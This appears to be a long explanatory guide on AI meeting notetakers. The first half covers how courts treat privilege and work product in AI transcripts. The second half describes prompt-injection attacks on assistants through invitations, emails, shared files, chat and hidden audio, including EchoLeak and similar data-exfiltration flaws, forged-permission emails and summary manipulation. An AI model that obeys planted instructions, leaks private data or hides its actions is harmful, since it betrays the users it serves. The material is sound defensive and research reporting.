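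Work product is material that a party or its representative prepared because of a lawsuit or the prospect of one. Under the federal civil rules, an engineer's notes on how to answer a threatened claim can qualify. The other side can still obtain such material if it has a substantial need and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship, though courts give a lawyer's thoughts much stronger protection.

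Voluntarily telling an outsider what a lawyer advised usually ends the privilege, even if the outsider is a friend. Work-product protection is lost only if the disclosure is to an opponent or makes it much more likely that an opponent will get the material. The tests differ because privilege exists to let clients speak frankly to their lawyers, and a client who repeats the conversation to others evidently didn't need it kept secret. Work-product protection lets each side prepare without the other seeing its work, which is still possible after showing a draft to a sympathetic expert. If a notetaker's vendor counts as an outsider, privilege is therefore at much greater risk than work-product protection.

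### Three rulings about chatbots

Bradley Heppner, a former chief executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defenses. His lawyers hadn't asked him to do this. The FBI seized the documents when it searched his home, and in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) a federal judge in New York let prosecutors read them.

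The documents failed the privilege test because Claude isn't a lawyer and because the conversations weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time let the company train on what users typed and disclose it to others, including government authorities. Judge Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but ruled against him on that too. He also held that the documents weren't work product, since Heppner's lawyers hadn't prepared or requested them and the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy.

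In a meeting with counsel, the lawyer and the client are talking to each other, so it matters much less that the software isn't a lawyer. The dispute would be about confidentiality. The most relevant part of *Heppner* on that question is a footnote, where Judge Rakoff wrote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. More helpfully for companies, Rakoff also wrote that if counsel had told Heppner to use Claude, the software "might arguably" have counted as the lawyer's agent. Neither remark was necessary to the result, so other judges can more easily disregard them.

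On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a litigant disclose her use of AI in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Patti, 2026). Sohyon Warner was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer, and the defendants had demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Judge Patti found that the demand was late and largely irrelevant, and that the material was Warner's work product. She hadn't waived that protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and she had disclosed nothing to an adversary.

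Archie Morgan, who was also suing a former employer without a lawyer, won a partial victory in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Braswell, 2026). Magistrate Judge Braswell in Colorado read the civil rule as protecting a party's own preparation, whether or not the party has a lawyer. She reasoned that sending material through another company's system doesn't forfeit all privacy, because otherwise no one with a Gmail account would have any. But she ordered Morgan to name any AI tool he had used on V2X's confidential documents, and barred both sides from putting such documents into AI tools without specific contractual protections.

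| | *Heppner* | *Warner* | *Morgan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI | Criminal defendant with lawyers | Civil plaintiff without a lawyer | Civil plaintiff without a lawyer |
| Main issue | Privilege and work product | Work product | Work product |
| Main reason | No lawyer involved, no confidentiality | No disclosure to an adversary | The rule covers a party's own preparation |
| Outcome | Prosecutors can read the documents | She keeps her material | He keeps his analysis but must name the tool |

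These parties were all individuals rather than companies, and none had recorded a meeting. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) also points out that Patti didn't address attorney-client privilege. A company that cites *Warner* to protect a lawyer's advice in a transcript would therefore be relying on a ruling about a different protection, which is harder to lose.

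Rakoff and Patti disagreed in principle about work product, although Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* argues that they applied the same principles to different facts. Rakoff expressly rejected an earlier ruling from his own district that had protected a client's own preparations, whereas Patti and Braswell both protected such preparations. Recent civil decisions that did not involve AI have also consistently protected them, according to Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026).

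### Rulings since March

In June, two state courts sided with litigants who had used ChatGPT. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Texas Business Court protected ChatGPT conversations as work product in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. This was the first such ruling for a party with a lawyer in an ordinary commercial case, which makes it more useful to companies than *Warner* or *Morgan*. The judge still ordered the party to produce pages that weren't work product and to identify every discovery document it had given to ChatGPT. The next day, a New York trial court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account.

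Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* the "lone outlier" and write that all four civil decisions distinguish it because Heppner acted apart from his lawyers. *Warner* can't have distinguished *Heppner*, since Patti signed his order a week before Rakoff published his reasons and doesn't mention the case. But their count is right, and most of the decisions favor protecting work product. Heppner has since been convicted of fraud and could challenge the ruling on appeal. No appellate court appears to have considered the question yet.

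The ruling closest to the case of a company notetaker, *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund v. Lane* (August 2026), did not concern privilege. Delaware's Court of Chancery had both the official minutes and AI transcripts of the same board meetings. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) gives an example of how they differed. According to the minutes, the board had adopted a defensive measure to protect stockholders, but in the transcript the chairman called it "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position." The transcripts were joint trial exhibits, and the judge cited them when assessing the board's motives.

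### Whether the vendor is an outsider or a scribe

An opponent would argue, much as the plaintiffs suing Otter do, that the vendor is a third party that may read or reuse the lawyer's words. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes the August ruling in that case as a finding that Otter was an eavesdropper. That description overstates a decision about allegations, but opponents will probably quote it anyway.

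The company would reply that the software does the job of a stenographer. Lawyers have long relied on secretaries, stenographers and interpreters, whose presence doesn't end the privilege. In 1961 a federal appeals court extended this reasoning to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Some courts have since required such an expert to be nearly indispensable. That test would be hard for a notetaker to pass, but those courts don't normally apply it to stenographers.

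Email provides the best support for the scribe argument. Law firms send advice through Google's and Microsoft's servers every day, and hardly anyone thinks this waives the privilege. Under New York and California statutes, a communication doesn't lose its privilege merely because it is electronic or because people who help deliver it could read it. Advocate's *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery* argues that California law gives litigants a stronger basis than *Heppner* for resisting waiver. A court would still have to decide whether summarizing a conversation is part of delivering it.

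The comparison with email is less convincing if the vendor trains on transcripts, because the vendor is then using clients' confidential information for its own purposes.

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) criticize the ruling and argue that a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege under it. Rakoff's point about Anthropic's privacy policy could apply to a translator offered under the same terms. But a translator conveys what a lawyer and client say to each other, while Heppner was asking the software for analysis. A court could use this difference to protect the translated conversation without rejecting *Heppner*.

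The same difference matters for what a notetaker does after the meeting. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling, but its title fits a chatbot better than software that only writes down what people said. In one of the first US rulings on AI recordings of medical visits, a judge in Washington state likened the audio to handwritten notes, according to AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. But a tool that keeps a memory of meetings also answers questions. A manager who asks it whether the company is liable for a defect, without involving counsel, is doing much the same as Heppner did.

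### Contract terms and settings

A company can make the scribe argument stronger through its choice of product and settings.

| Term or setting | Helps the company | Helps its opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The contract forbids it | The vendor may train on transcripts |
| Disclosure | Only to subcontractors that the service needs, under equally strict duties | The vendor may share data more widely |
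| Deletion | The vendor must delete on request | The vendor may keep copies |
| Account | One that the company manages | An employee's free account |
| Lawyer's role | Counsel asked for the transcript to help her give advice | The notetaker joined by default |
| Distribution | People who need the advice | Everyone on the invitation |

The terms on training, disclosure and deletion come from Braswell's order in *Morgan*, which also requires a party to keep written proof of them. The order protected the other side's confidential documents, not privileged advice, but a judge deciding whether a vendor could be trusted with legal advice might well look for similar terms. DLA Piper's *Are AI-generated documents protected from discovery* (2026) recommends business accounts that keep each customer's data separate and written evidence that counsel directed the use of AI, though neither step guarantees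 protection.

It is hard to verify that an AI provider has deleted confidential data. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in Kansas, Alan Tillman had promised to follow a court order requiring written safeguards before either side submitted confidential files to an AI tool. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that Tillman could delete his own folder but said he "cannot independently certify" what the AI provider kept in its backups. He also argued that he had never uploaded anything, because the files stayed on his hard drive. On December 2, 2026, the judge ruled that giving the software access to the files counted as submitting them. The ruling interpreted that order, not privilege law, but a company whose notetaker runs on a laptop shouldn't assume that a judge would treat the conversation as having stayed there.

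Even with a good contract, an AI notetaker's default sharing settings can expose privileged conversations. Clifford Chance describes a New Jersey discrimination suit by Lindsay Waninger, a scientist whose employer dismissed her on a video call in February 2025. Her colleagues kept talking after she left, and the notetaker, Fireflies, sent her the transcript, which quoted one of them hoping that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". If the colleagues had stayed on to hear a lawyer's advice about her dismissal, the software would presumably have sent her that too.

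### The New York City Bar's advice to lawyers

The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued on December 22, 2025, covers recorded conversations between lawyers and clients. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, it requires lawyers to notify clients and get their consent whenever an AI system records their calls. This is stricter than New York law, which requires only one party to consent to a recording. FMG Law's *Ethical Ramifications of Using AI in Attorney-Client Conversations* explains that the association found no rule specific to AI notetaking and applied the general ethical prohibition on recording conversations without consent.

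Even with consent, the opinion asks lawyers to consider whether a recording serves the client at all, given the risks to confidentiality and privilege. They should find out where the vendor stores the data, whether an opponent could obtain it, and whether the vendor uses it to train AI models. Before keeping a transcript or summary, they should check it for accuracy, because somebody may rely on it years later and an informal remark may carry more weight in writing. For example, a lawyer who says "you're probably fine" on a call may not want those words to be read later as her considered advice.

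The opinion also covers clients who bring their own notetaker, which is probably the more common problem in a company. The lawyer must warn the client that it could lose confidentiality and privilege by using the notetaker. At the start of a meeting she didn't organize, an in-house lawyer may have to give this warning to whoever switched on the tool.

Such opinions guide lawyers' conduct but don't bind courts, so a lawyer who follows this one could still lose a privilege dispute. 2Civility, an Illinois website on professionalism in the law, says that recording may also discourage lawyers from thinking aloud or admitting weaknesses in a case, and clients from sharing sensitive details.

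### Ten minutes of legal advice in a safety meeting

Suppose the manufacturer with the cracked valve holds an hour-long safety meeting in April, before any customer has threatened to sue. Ruth, its in-house lawyer, speaks for ten minutes about whether the company must warn customers. The AI notetaker emails the transcript to all 12 invited employees, including two who never joined the call. Owen, an engineer, forwards it to a contact at the supplier that makes the valve bodies. A customer later sues over a burst valve and requests the transcript.

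Ruth's presence doesn't make the whole hour privileged. Courts commonly ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication, and 50 minutes of test results and schedules mostly wouldn't qualify. The privilege doesn't match her ten minutes exactly, either. An engineer's question to her about the duty to warn is probably privileged. If she spent two minutes arranging the next meeting, that part isn't.

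At 180 words a minute, the company would have to find and redact roughly 1,800 of 10,800 words. If the software attributed some of Ruth's words to somebody else, a reviewer who searched for her name would miss them and might hand over her advice by mistake. The reviewer would also have to check the summary and the task list, where an entry like "add warning label, per legal" could reveal what she recommended.

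The customer might next argue that the notetaker itself ended the privilege. A federal court hearing an injury claim under state law would normally apply that state's privilege rules, so a statute like New York's or California's could help the company. The company would have a good argument if it used a managed account whose vendor couldn't train on the transcript, and a much weaker one if Owen had recorded the meeting on a free account that allowed training.

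Sending Ruth's advice to 12 colleagues is fine if they need it for their work. A sales manager who missed the call but has to answer customers' questions about the valve probably needs it. If the other absentee works in payroll and was on the invitation by mistake, the customer could argue that the company didn't treat the advice as confidential.

Owen's email to the supplier is the greatest danger because the supplier is an outsider, but the privilege belongs to the company, and an engineer generally has no authority to give it up. If Ruth finds out on Monday and demands on Tuesday that the supplier delete the transcript, she has a good chance of saving the privilege, but if she waits four months, a judge may decide that the company accepted the disclosure.

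If the company loses the privilege, the customer may ask for Ruth's other advice about the valve. CLS Blue Sky Blog cites a 1981 appeals ruling for the widely held rule that voluntarily disclosing privileged advice also waives the privilege for other communications on the same subject. Courts often don't extend the waiver that far when a company hasn't tried to use the disclosed advice to help its case.

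The work-product doctrine probably won't protect the April transcript, since the notetaker records every safety meeting and nobody had threatened to sue. If Ruth had instead called the meeting in late May, after the customer's lawyer wrote, to plan the company's defense, her analysis would probably qualify. Owen could then send it to an outside laboratory working on the defense without losing that protection. Sending it to the supplier might waive the protection, because the two companies could end up blaming each other for the cracks.

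Even in May, Ruth would be safer with her own notes than with a transcript. In *Warner*, Patti also refused to make the defendants hand over two internal investigation reports, after concluding that no witness interviewed by in-house counsel had given a recorded or verbatim statement. A transcript of engineers describing the cracks would contain far more of their words than of Ruth's thoughts, so the customer could more easily show a need for it. The federal rules also let a witness obtain a near-verbatim record of her own statement, even if it is work product.

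Ruth could ask the group to stop the notetaker before she speaks, check that everyone still on the call needs her advice, and write half a page of notes herself afterward. The customer's lawyers could still read the transcript of the other 50 minutes, including what the engineers said about the cracks.

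## Prompt injection through speech, invitations and shared documents

Anyone whose words reach a meeting assistant can try to give it instructions. A supplier on the call, a client who shares a document or a stranger who sends a calendar invitation could say or write something that makes the assistant produce a misleading summary or send out private information. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and nobody has found a complete defense against it.

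### Why a model confuses content with instructions

When a user asks for a summary of a meeting, the software joins the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the transcript into one sequence of text. The language model runs the same computations on all of it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) explains that the model therefore has no hard boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark where the transcript begins and train the model to give less authority to what follows, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the transcript.

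Older software has a firmer defense against injected commands because it can keep commands and data apart. If a customer types a database command into the surname field, a well-written program stores it as an odd surname. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that this kind of strict checking doesn't work for natural language, which has no fixed format. Meetings are also full of commands. "Send Dana the budget" could be a task for a colleague, a joke or a request to the assistant.

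Gupta and Tembey describe an experiment by other researchers that measured how closely a model's internal representation of planted text resembled its representation of a user's own words. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the resemblance was weakest and 70% when it was strongest. Recognizing an attack doesn't always stop a model from going along with it. Another study they cite examined 634 cases in which a small open model's internal signals showed that it had encountered an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action.

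### From an invitation to a leaked price

Suppose Paul, a purchasing manager, is choosing between two suppliers. Someone at one of them invites him to a product demonstration. Paul doesn't read to the end of the invitation's description, where the sender has asked his AI assistant to look up the rival's offer and pass on the price.

The next morning, Paul asks the assistant to prepare him for the day's meetings, and it retrieves the invitation. If the model treats the supplier's paragraph as part of Paul's request, it searches his mailbox for the rival's offer. Access controls don't prevent this, because Paul is allowed to open the offer and the assistant uses his permissions.

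The price still has to reach the supplier. The assistant might put it in an email, in a calendar event the supplier can see, or in a web address that Paul's software loads automatically. Meanwhile, Paul gets a normal-looking briefing.

The attack fails if the assistant never retrieves the invitation, the model ignores the paragraph, or other software blocks the outgoing message. But a supplier who only wants to influence Paul doesn't need to send any data out. The supplier could use the paragraph to tell the assistant to describe the supplier's product as the safer choice.

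### What access each route requires

| Route | What the attacker needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | A place on the call | Apparently no notetaker so far |
| Sound people don't notice | A way to get audio into the recording, and the inner workings of the model or a close relative | Open and commercial voice models |
| Chat | Permission to post where the assistant reads | AI agents in workplace chat |
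| Calendar invitation | The victim's email address | Gemini |
| Email | The victim's email address | Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Shared file | A victim who uses the assistant on the file | Copilot and Gemini |

Influencing an AI notetaker's summary through speech takes no technical skill. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) expect people to learn to speak with the summary in mind as well as their colleagues. Someone who wants a point recorded can call it the "key takeaway", repeat it, and make it early or when the subject changes. Evron and Schneier cite research showing that summarizing models give extra weight to such statements, but they did not test a notetaker. The technique would be hard to ban because clear speakers already talk this way.

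There doesn't seem to be a published test of giving a notetaker a direct spoken command. This would probably be awkward for an attacker, because colleagues would hear the command and the transcript would preserve it. It would be easier for a guest who stayed on the call after everyone else had left.

Malicious instructions are less conspicuous in chat, since a participant can paste in a long message that the others scroll past. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports on an attack that affects agents in Microsoft Teams, Slack and Discord. The planted message makes the agent write a link containing private data, and the chat software sends that data to the attacker when it fetches a preview of the link. The demonstration concerned workplace chat in general, but a meeting assistant that reads the chat and posts its answers there could have the same weakness.

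### Sound people don't notice

An attacker may also be able to hide an instruction in a recording. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted clips of speech, music and background sound until a model responded as they wanted. They made the changes sound like the natural echo of a room, so a listener would hear nothing suspicious.

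Researchers attacked 13 openly available models that take in sound directly, without first transcribing it. The attacks made the models refuse requests, give false information or misuse tools, among other things. Average success across the six kinds of misbehavior ranged from 79% to 96%, even though the attackers didn't know what the user would ask. The researchers also tried to make three models that could use tools look up the user's calendar and email it to the attacker. This worked in 95%, 83% and 59% of trials. The model with the 59% rate often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

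The attack also worked on commercial voice models, two from Mistral and one from Microsoft Azure, and made them misuse tools in 41% to 65% of trials. The researchers used clips that had already worked on related open models, so untested clips would probably succeed less often.

This attack is less of a threat to an ordinary notetaker because the attacker needs access to the inner workings of the target model or a similar one. Chen and colleagues tested the commercial models through their programming interfaces, not in complete products or on physical devices. Their results therefore don't show whether the hidden signal would still work when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone in a conference room.

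The attack also worked less often in longer recordings. Altering 15 seconds of audio fooled the smallest model 97% of the time in a one-minute clip but 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds raised the success rate in the ten-minute clip to 89%. The researchers' hardware couldn't handle longer clips, so the attack remains untested on hour-long meetings.

Many notetakers transcribe speech first and give the summarizing model only the text, so an instruction hidden in the audio would reach the model only if it appeared as words in the transcript, where somebody could read it. Chen and colleagues name ChatGPT's recording mode and Zoom's AI Companion as possible targets, but they report no attack on either. The risk will grow if vendors switch to models that process meeting audio directly.

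### EchoLeak and later flaws in Copilot

Attacks through email have already worked on finished products. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions, which Copilot retrieved and followed when the employee later asked it a question. Copilot put sensitive information into the web address of an image, and the employee's software sent that information to the attacker when it tried to load the image. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

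Microsoft had a classifier to detect injections, a filter to remove outside links and a list of websites from which images could load. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got around all three. It got around the list by going through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and knew of no attacks on customers. The company rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it as 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

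Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world prompt injection attack to need no click from the victim, but its method of leaking data through images was older. The security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that he reported such a leak in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. He and others have since found more flaws in Copilot.

| Flaw | Way in | What the victim does | Fixed |
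|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asks Copilot a question | May 2025 |
| Copirate 365 | Shared document | Types anything to Copilot in the document | March 2026 |
| "Word worm" | Word document | Has Copilot use it to write a report | Still open in late July 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Link | Opens the link | By August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Email | Makes an ordinary request to Copilot | September to November 2026 |

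In one of Rehberger's demonstrations, a user opened a shared Word document and typed only "hi there" to Copilot. Instructions in the document made Copilot find an email containing a secret code and send its contents to Rehberger's server. Microsoft took almost five months to finish fixing this. Some of his other attacks planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory.

The "Word worm" is hidden text in a document that can make Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy the same hidden text into the finished file, Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*. The copied text then affects the next document Copilot makes from that file. Microsoft had issued two fixes, but neither closed the underlying flaw.

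Attacks that use links require more action from the victim. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes one that could steal data after a single click. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers CoSnitch, which the security company Varonis discovered partly by questioning Copilot about itself.

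*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, describes three new ways to steal data from Copilot by email without the user clicking anything. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft had patched all three by November 15, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

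Researchers found these flaws first, which is reassuring, but a victim might not notice a successful attack. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research tool, sent data directly from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the victim's browser and the employer's security software might therefore have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Invitations sent to Gemini

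Calendar invitations are useful to attackers because strangers can send them and people often ask their assistants what is on the calendar. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants using invitations, emails and shared documents. After a user asked an ordinary question about their emails or meetings, Gemini could delete calendar events, leak emails, start a Zoom call that showed the user on video, or open the windows of an apartment with connected devices. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

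Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring more user confirmations for sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injections. The researchers had rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, and they estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

The security company Miggo then found another calendar attack. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the planted instructions made Gemini summarize the victim's private meetings and put the summary into a new calendar event, where the attacker could read it. Google had also mitigated this flaw by January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the instructions got past Google's defenses because each looked plausible on its own. Creating a calendar event,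 for example, is a normal request for an assistant.

### A competition with 271,588 attempts

Individual flaws show that an attack can work but not how often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controls the text of a marketing email and must use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its answer gave no sign of it.

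The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, although within the Claude family the more capable models did better.

Even the lowest rate could matter, because an outsider can send many emails. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 200 worked would be 63%:

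1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attackers would usually find prompt injection harder than the contestants did, because contestants could read the whole conversation, knew exactly which action to cause, and saw the model's reply before trying again. But real attackers can reuse attacks that worked elsewhere. The few attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, and one template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

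Newer models may resist prompt injection better. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The labs have released several more generations since, so the competition's figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Why agents may always be open to injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that a deeper problem would remain even if better training eventually stopped models from following hidden commands. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and state that the department head has approved it. The assistant should process the refund if the claim is true, but if it is false, the email is an attack, even though it contains nothing that looks like a hidden command.

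The argument can be put in simple mathematics. Suppose the assistant receives the same message in both cases, cannot check the claim, and acts on such messages with probability p. Then:

chance of carrying out the attack = p

chance of blocking the genuine request = 1 − p

When genuine requests and attacks use the same words, the share of genuine requests an assistant fails to carry out and the share of attacks it acts on always add up to 100%. An assistant that acts on 90% of these messages fails 10% of the genuine requests and falls for 90% of the attacks. A more capable model faces the same trade-off because it receives the same words. To distinguish the two, it needs more evidence, such as a record of the approval or an answer from the user.

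The paper's title overstates what the proof establishes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that a true and a false request will always look identical. Whether they do depends on what the assistant can verify. They also write that defenses aren't futile.

One set of experiments suggests that models often treat false claims as true even when there is reason to doubt them. An AI model wrote emails designed to make an assistant send a reply when its user had asked only for a summary. The attacking model could revise each email up to 15 times, in three separate runs, and it eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Without revision, the emails succeeded in 0.67%. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message in which the user had given permission.

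The attacking model had access to the assistant's standing instructions, which an outsider normally wouldn't have. But the finished emails, written to attack Claude Sonnet 4.6, also worked against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

The same could happen in a meeting. If a customer says that Paul agreed yesterday to share the sales forecast, the transcript contains the claim but no evidence for it. A colleague might remember that Paul was on vacation yesterday, but the assistant would have to check his calendar.

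Some defenses limit what a model can do after a lie has misled it, so they don't require it to detect lies. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues) proposed a system that plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside content. An email can then supply a detail, such as a date, but cannot add a step. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also want designs that restrict agents' abilities and keep untrusted text from steering them.

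Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that this kind of isolation would also make an assistant ignore genuine approvals. That is a serious problem for an agent that handles refunds without supervision, but much less so for a notetaker, which can write a good summary without acting on anything said in the meeting. If a task needs approval, the assistant can ask the user, a remedy that both sides accept.

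### Private data, outsiders' words and a way to send

The harm an injection can do depends on what the assistant can access. Rehberger uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. A notetaker that sees only one call with a customer has little to leak that the customer didn't hear. If it can also search the company's email, the customer may say something that causes it to retrieve confidential information. If it can also send messages, it may send that information to the customer.

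Companies can unknowingly give an assistant a way to send data out, since it can do so by loading an image or previewing a link. Automatic recaps may be another way. If a notetaker can draw on internal files and sends its summary to everyone on the invitation, a customer who injects an instruction during the call could find the company's lowest acceptable price in the recap.

PromptArmor's *Attacker Takes Over Zoom AI* describes an attack on ZoomMate, Zoom's AI agent, which can read a user's meetings and connected files and run code with unrestricted internet access. In the demonstration, the user had installed a malicious add-on for writing weekly meeting reports. The add-on connected ZoomMate to an attacker's server, which let the attacker take transcripts and messages. The user received a normal report, and clicking "stop" didn't end the connection.

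PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for such risks, did not report the internet access to Zoom as a flaw because it considers the access an intended feature. It believes text planted in an email could start the same attack, although its demonstration used the add-on.

Blocking an assistant from sending data out doesn't prevent attackers from using it to mislead people. Researchers at Permiso, a security company, found that text in an email could make Copilot display a false security warning in its summary. Users learn to distrust suspicious emails, but "that skepticism does not transfer to AI-generated summaries," Permiso's Andi Ahmeti told eSecurityPlanet, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*. The results differed between Outlook and Teams, so a company that tests Copilot in one shouldn't assume it is equally safe in the other.

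### What current defenses achieve

Injection detectors help mainly against attacks that use familiar wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection classifiers on pairs of emails that differed in only one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to act. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. This was a hard test, because the emails contained none of the wording that such classifiers learn to recognize.

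Gupta and Tembey tested five detectors that examine a model's internal signals. On the same measure, the top score was 0.84 on one model and 0.94 on the other, each from a different detector. A detector that checks whether the model's attention has moved away from the user's request was best at spotting attacks that succeeded, scoring 0.95 and 0.89. All five need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the vendor to run them.

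Even a low rate of false alarms can make a detector impractical. Chen and colleagues asked an audio model to check its own answers for signs of an attack. This self-check caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. If 10 of 10,000 recordings contained an attack, it would find about three and raise roughly 400 false alarms. A detector based on the model's attention found 93% of the attacks, but only 69% once the attackers adjusted to it.

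Training a model to resist injections can make it more vulnerable to some of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an open Llama model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email falsely claimed permission, SecAlign sent an unauthorized reply 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the original. Both models resisted a set of more obvious attacks.

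Clear instructions from the user can prevent some unauthorized messages. In 100 scenarios, an email from a colleague combined an authorized task with an unauthorized request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 0% and 12%. None of the scenarios involved deception, so an attacker who forged the approval might still succeed.

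Rehberger thinks the only part of the trifecta a vendor can realistically restrict is the assistant's ability to communicate with the outside. EchoLeak and ReLeak got past such restrictions, so the restrictions need regular testing. He recommends letting an assistant open a web address by itself only if the address already appears in a public search index, because an address the assistant made up to carry stolen data won't be in the index. He credits Google and OpenAI with doing this, and concedes that small amounts of data could still leak.

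A company can enforce some limits itself, such as blocking the notetaker from browsing the web, which it rarely needs to do, and having a person read the recap before sending it. When outsiders are on the call, the company can restrict the notetaker to that meeting's transcript, so that an injected instruction can't make it send confidential information from elsewhere. An outsider could still distort the summary, which is another reason to have someone who was on the call check it.

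## Leaks, false entries and misuse of the meeting memory

An injected instruction can put false information into one summary, but an assistant with a lasting memory may store that information and repeat it for months. The memory is also worth stealing because it makes years of unguarded conversation searchable in one place. It can leak even without an attacker, most simply when the software emails a transcript to the wrong people.

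### Conversation after somebody leaves

In 2024 Otter recorded a Zoom call between Alex Bilzerian, a researcher and engineer, and a venture capital firm. It then emailed him the transcript, which included hours of the investors' private conversation after the meeting, according to Fortune (2024). The software was working normally. Unless users choose other settings, it can send the whole record to everyone who attended, including people who left early.

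In a similar case, Fireflies sent Lindsay Waninger what her colleagues said after they dismissed her. She sued in August 2026, 18 months after the call, according to Clifford Chance. Joe Lazzarotti, a lawyer who advises companies on such mishaps, told Fortune that they create "some of the most excruciating problems".

Muting the microphone may not keep remarks out of the transcript. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes the case of Isaac Naor, a software designer who received an Otter transcript containing remarks the other participant had made about him while she was muted. Presumably Otter took sound directly from her microphone, which Zoom's mute button doesn't switch off.

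A notetaker can also join a meeting without its owner. AI Incident Database's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* (2026) describes a doctor who left an Ontario hospital in 2023. The hospital kept sending invitations to his personal email address for meetings about liver patients. In September 2024 he installed Otter and connected it to his calendar, and the software joined one of these meetings by itself. It then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to all 65 people on the invitation, disclosing health information about seven patients.

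The hospital asked the recipients to delete the email, but 12 had not confirmed doing so when the province's privacy commissioner reviewed the case. The commissioner recommended that the hospital use virtual lobbies, where a host must admit each participant, and revoke departing staff's access immediately.

### Files that too many people can open

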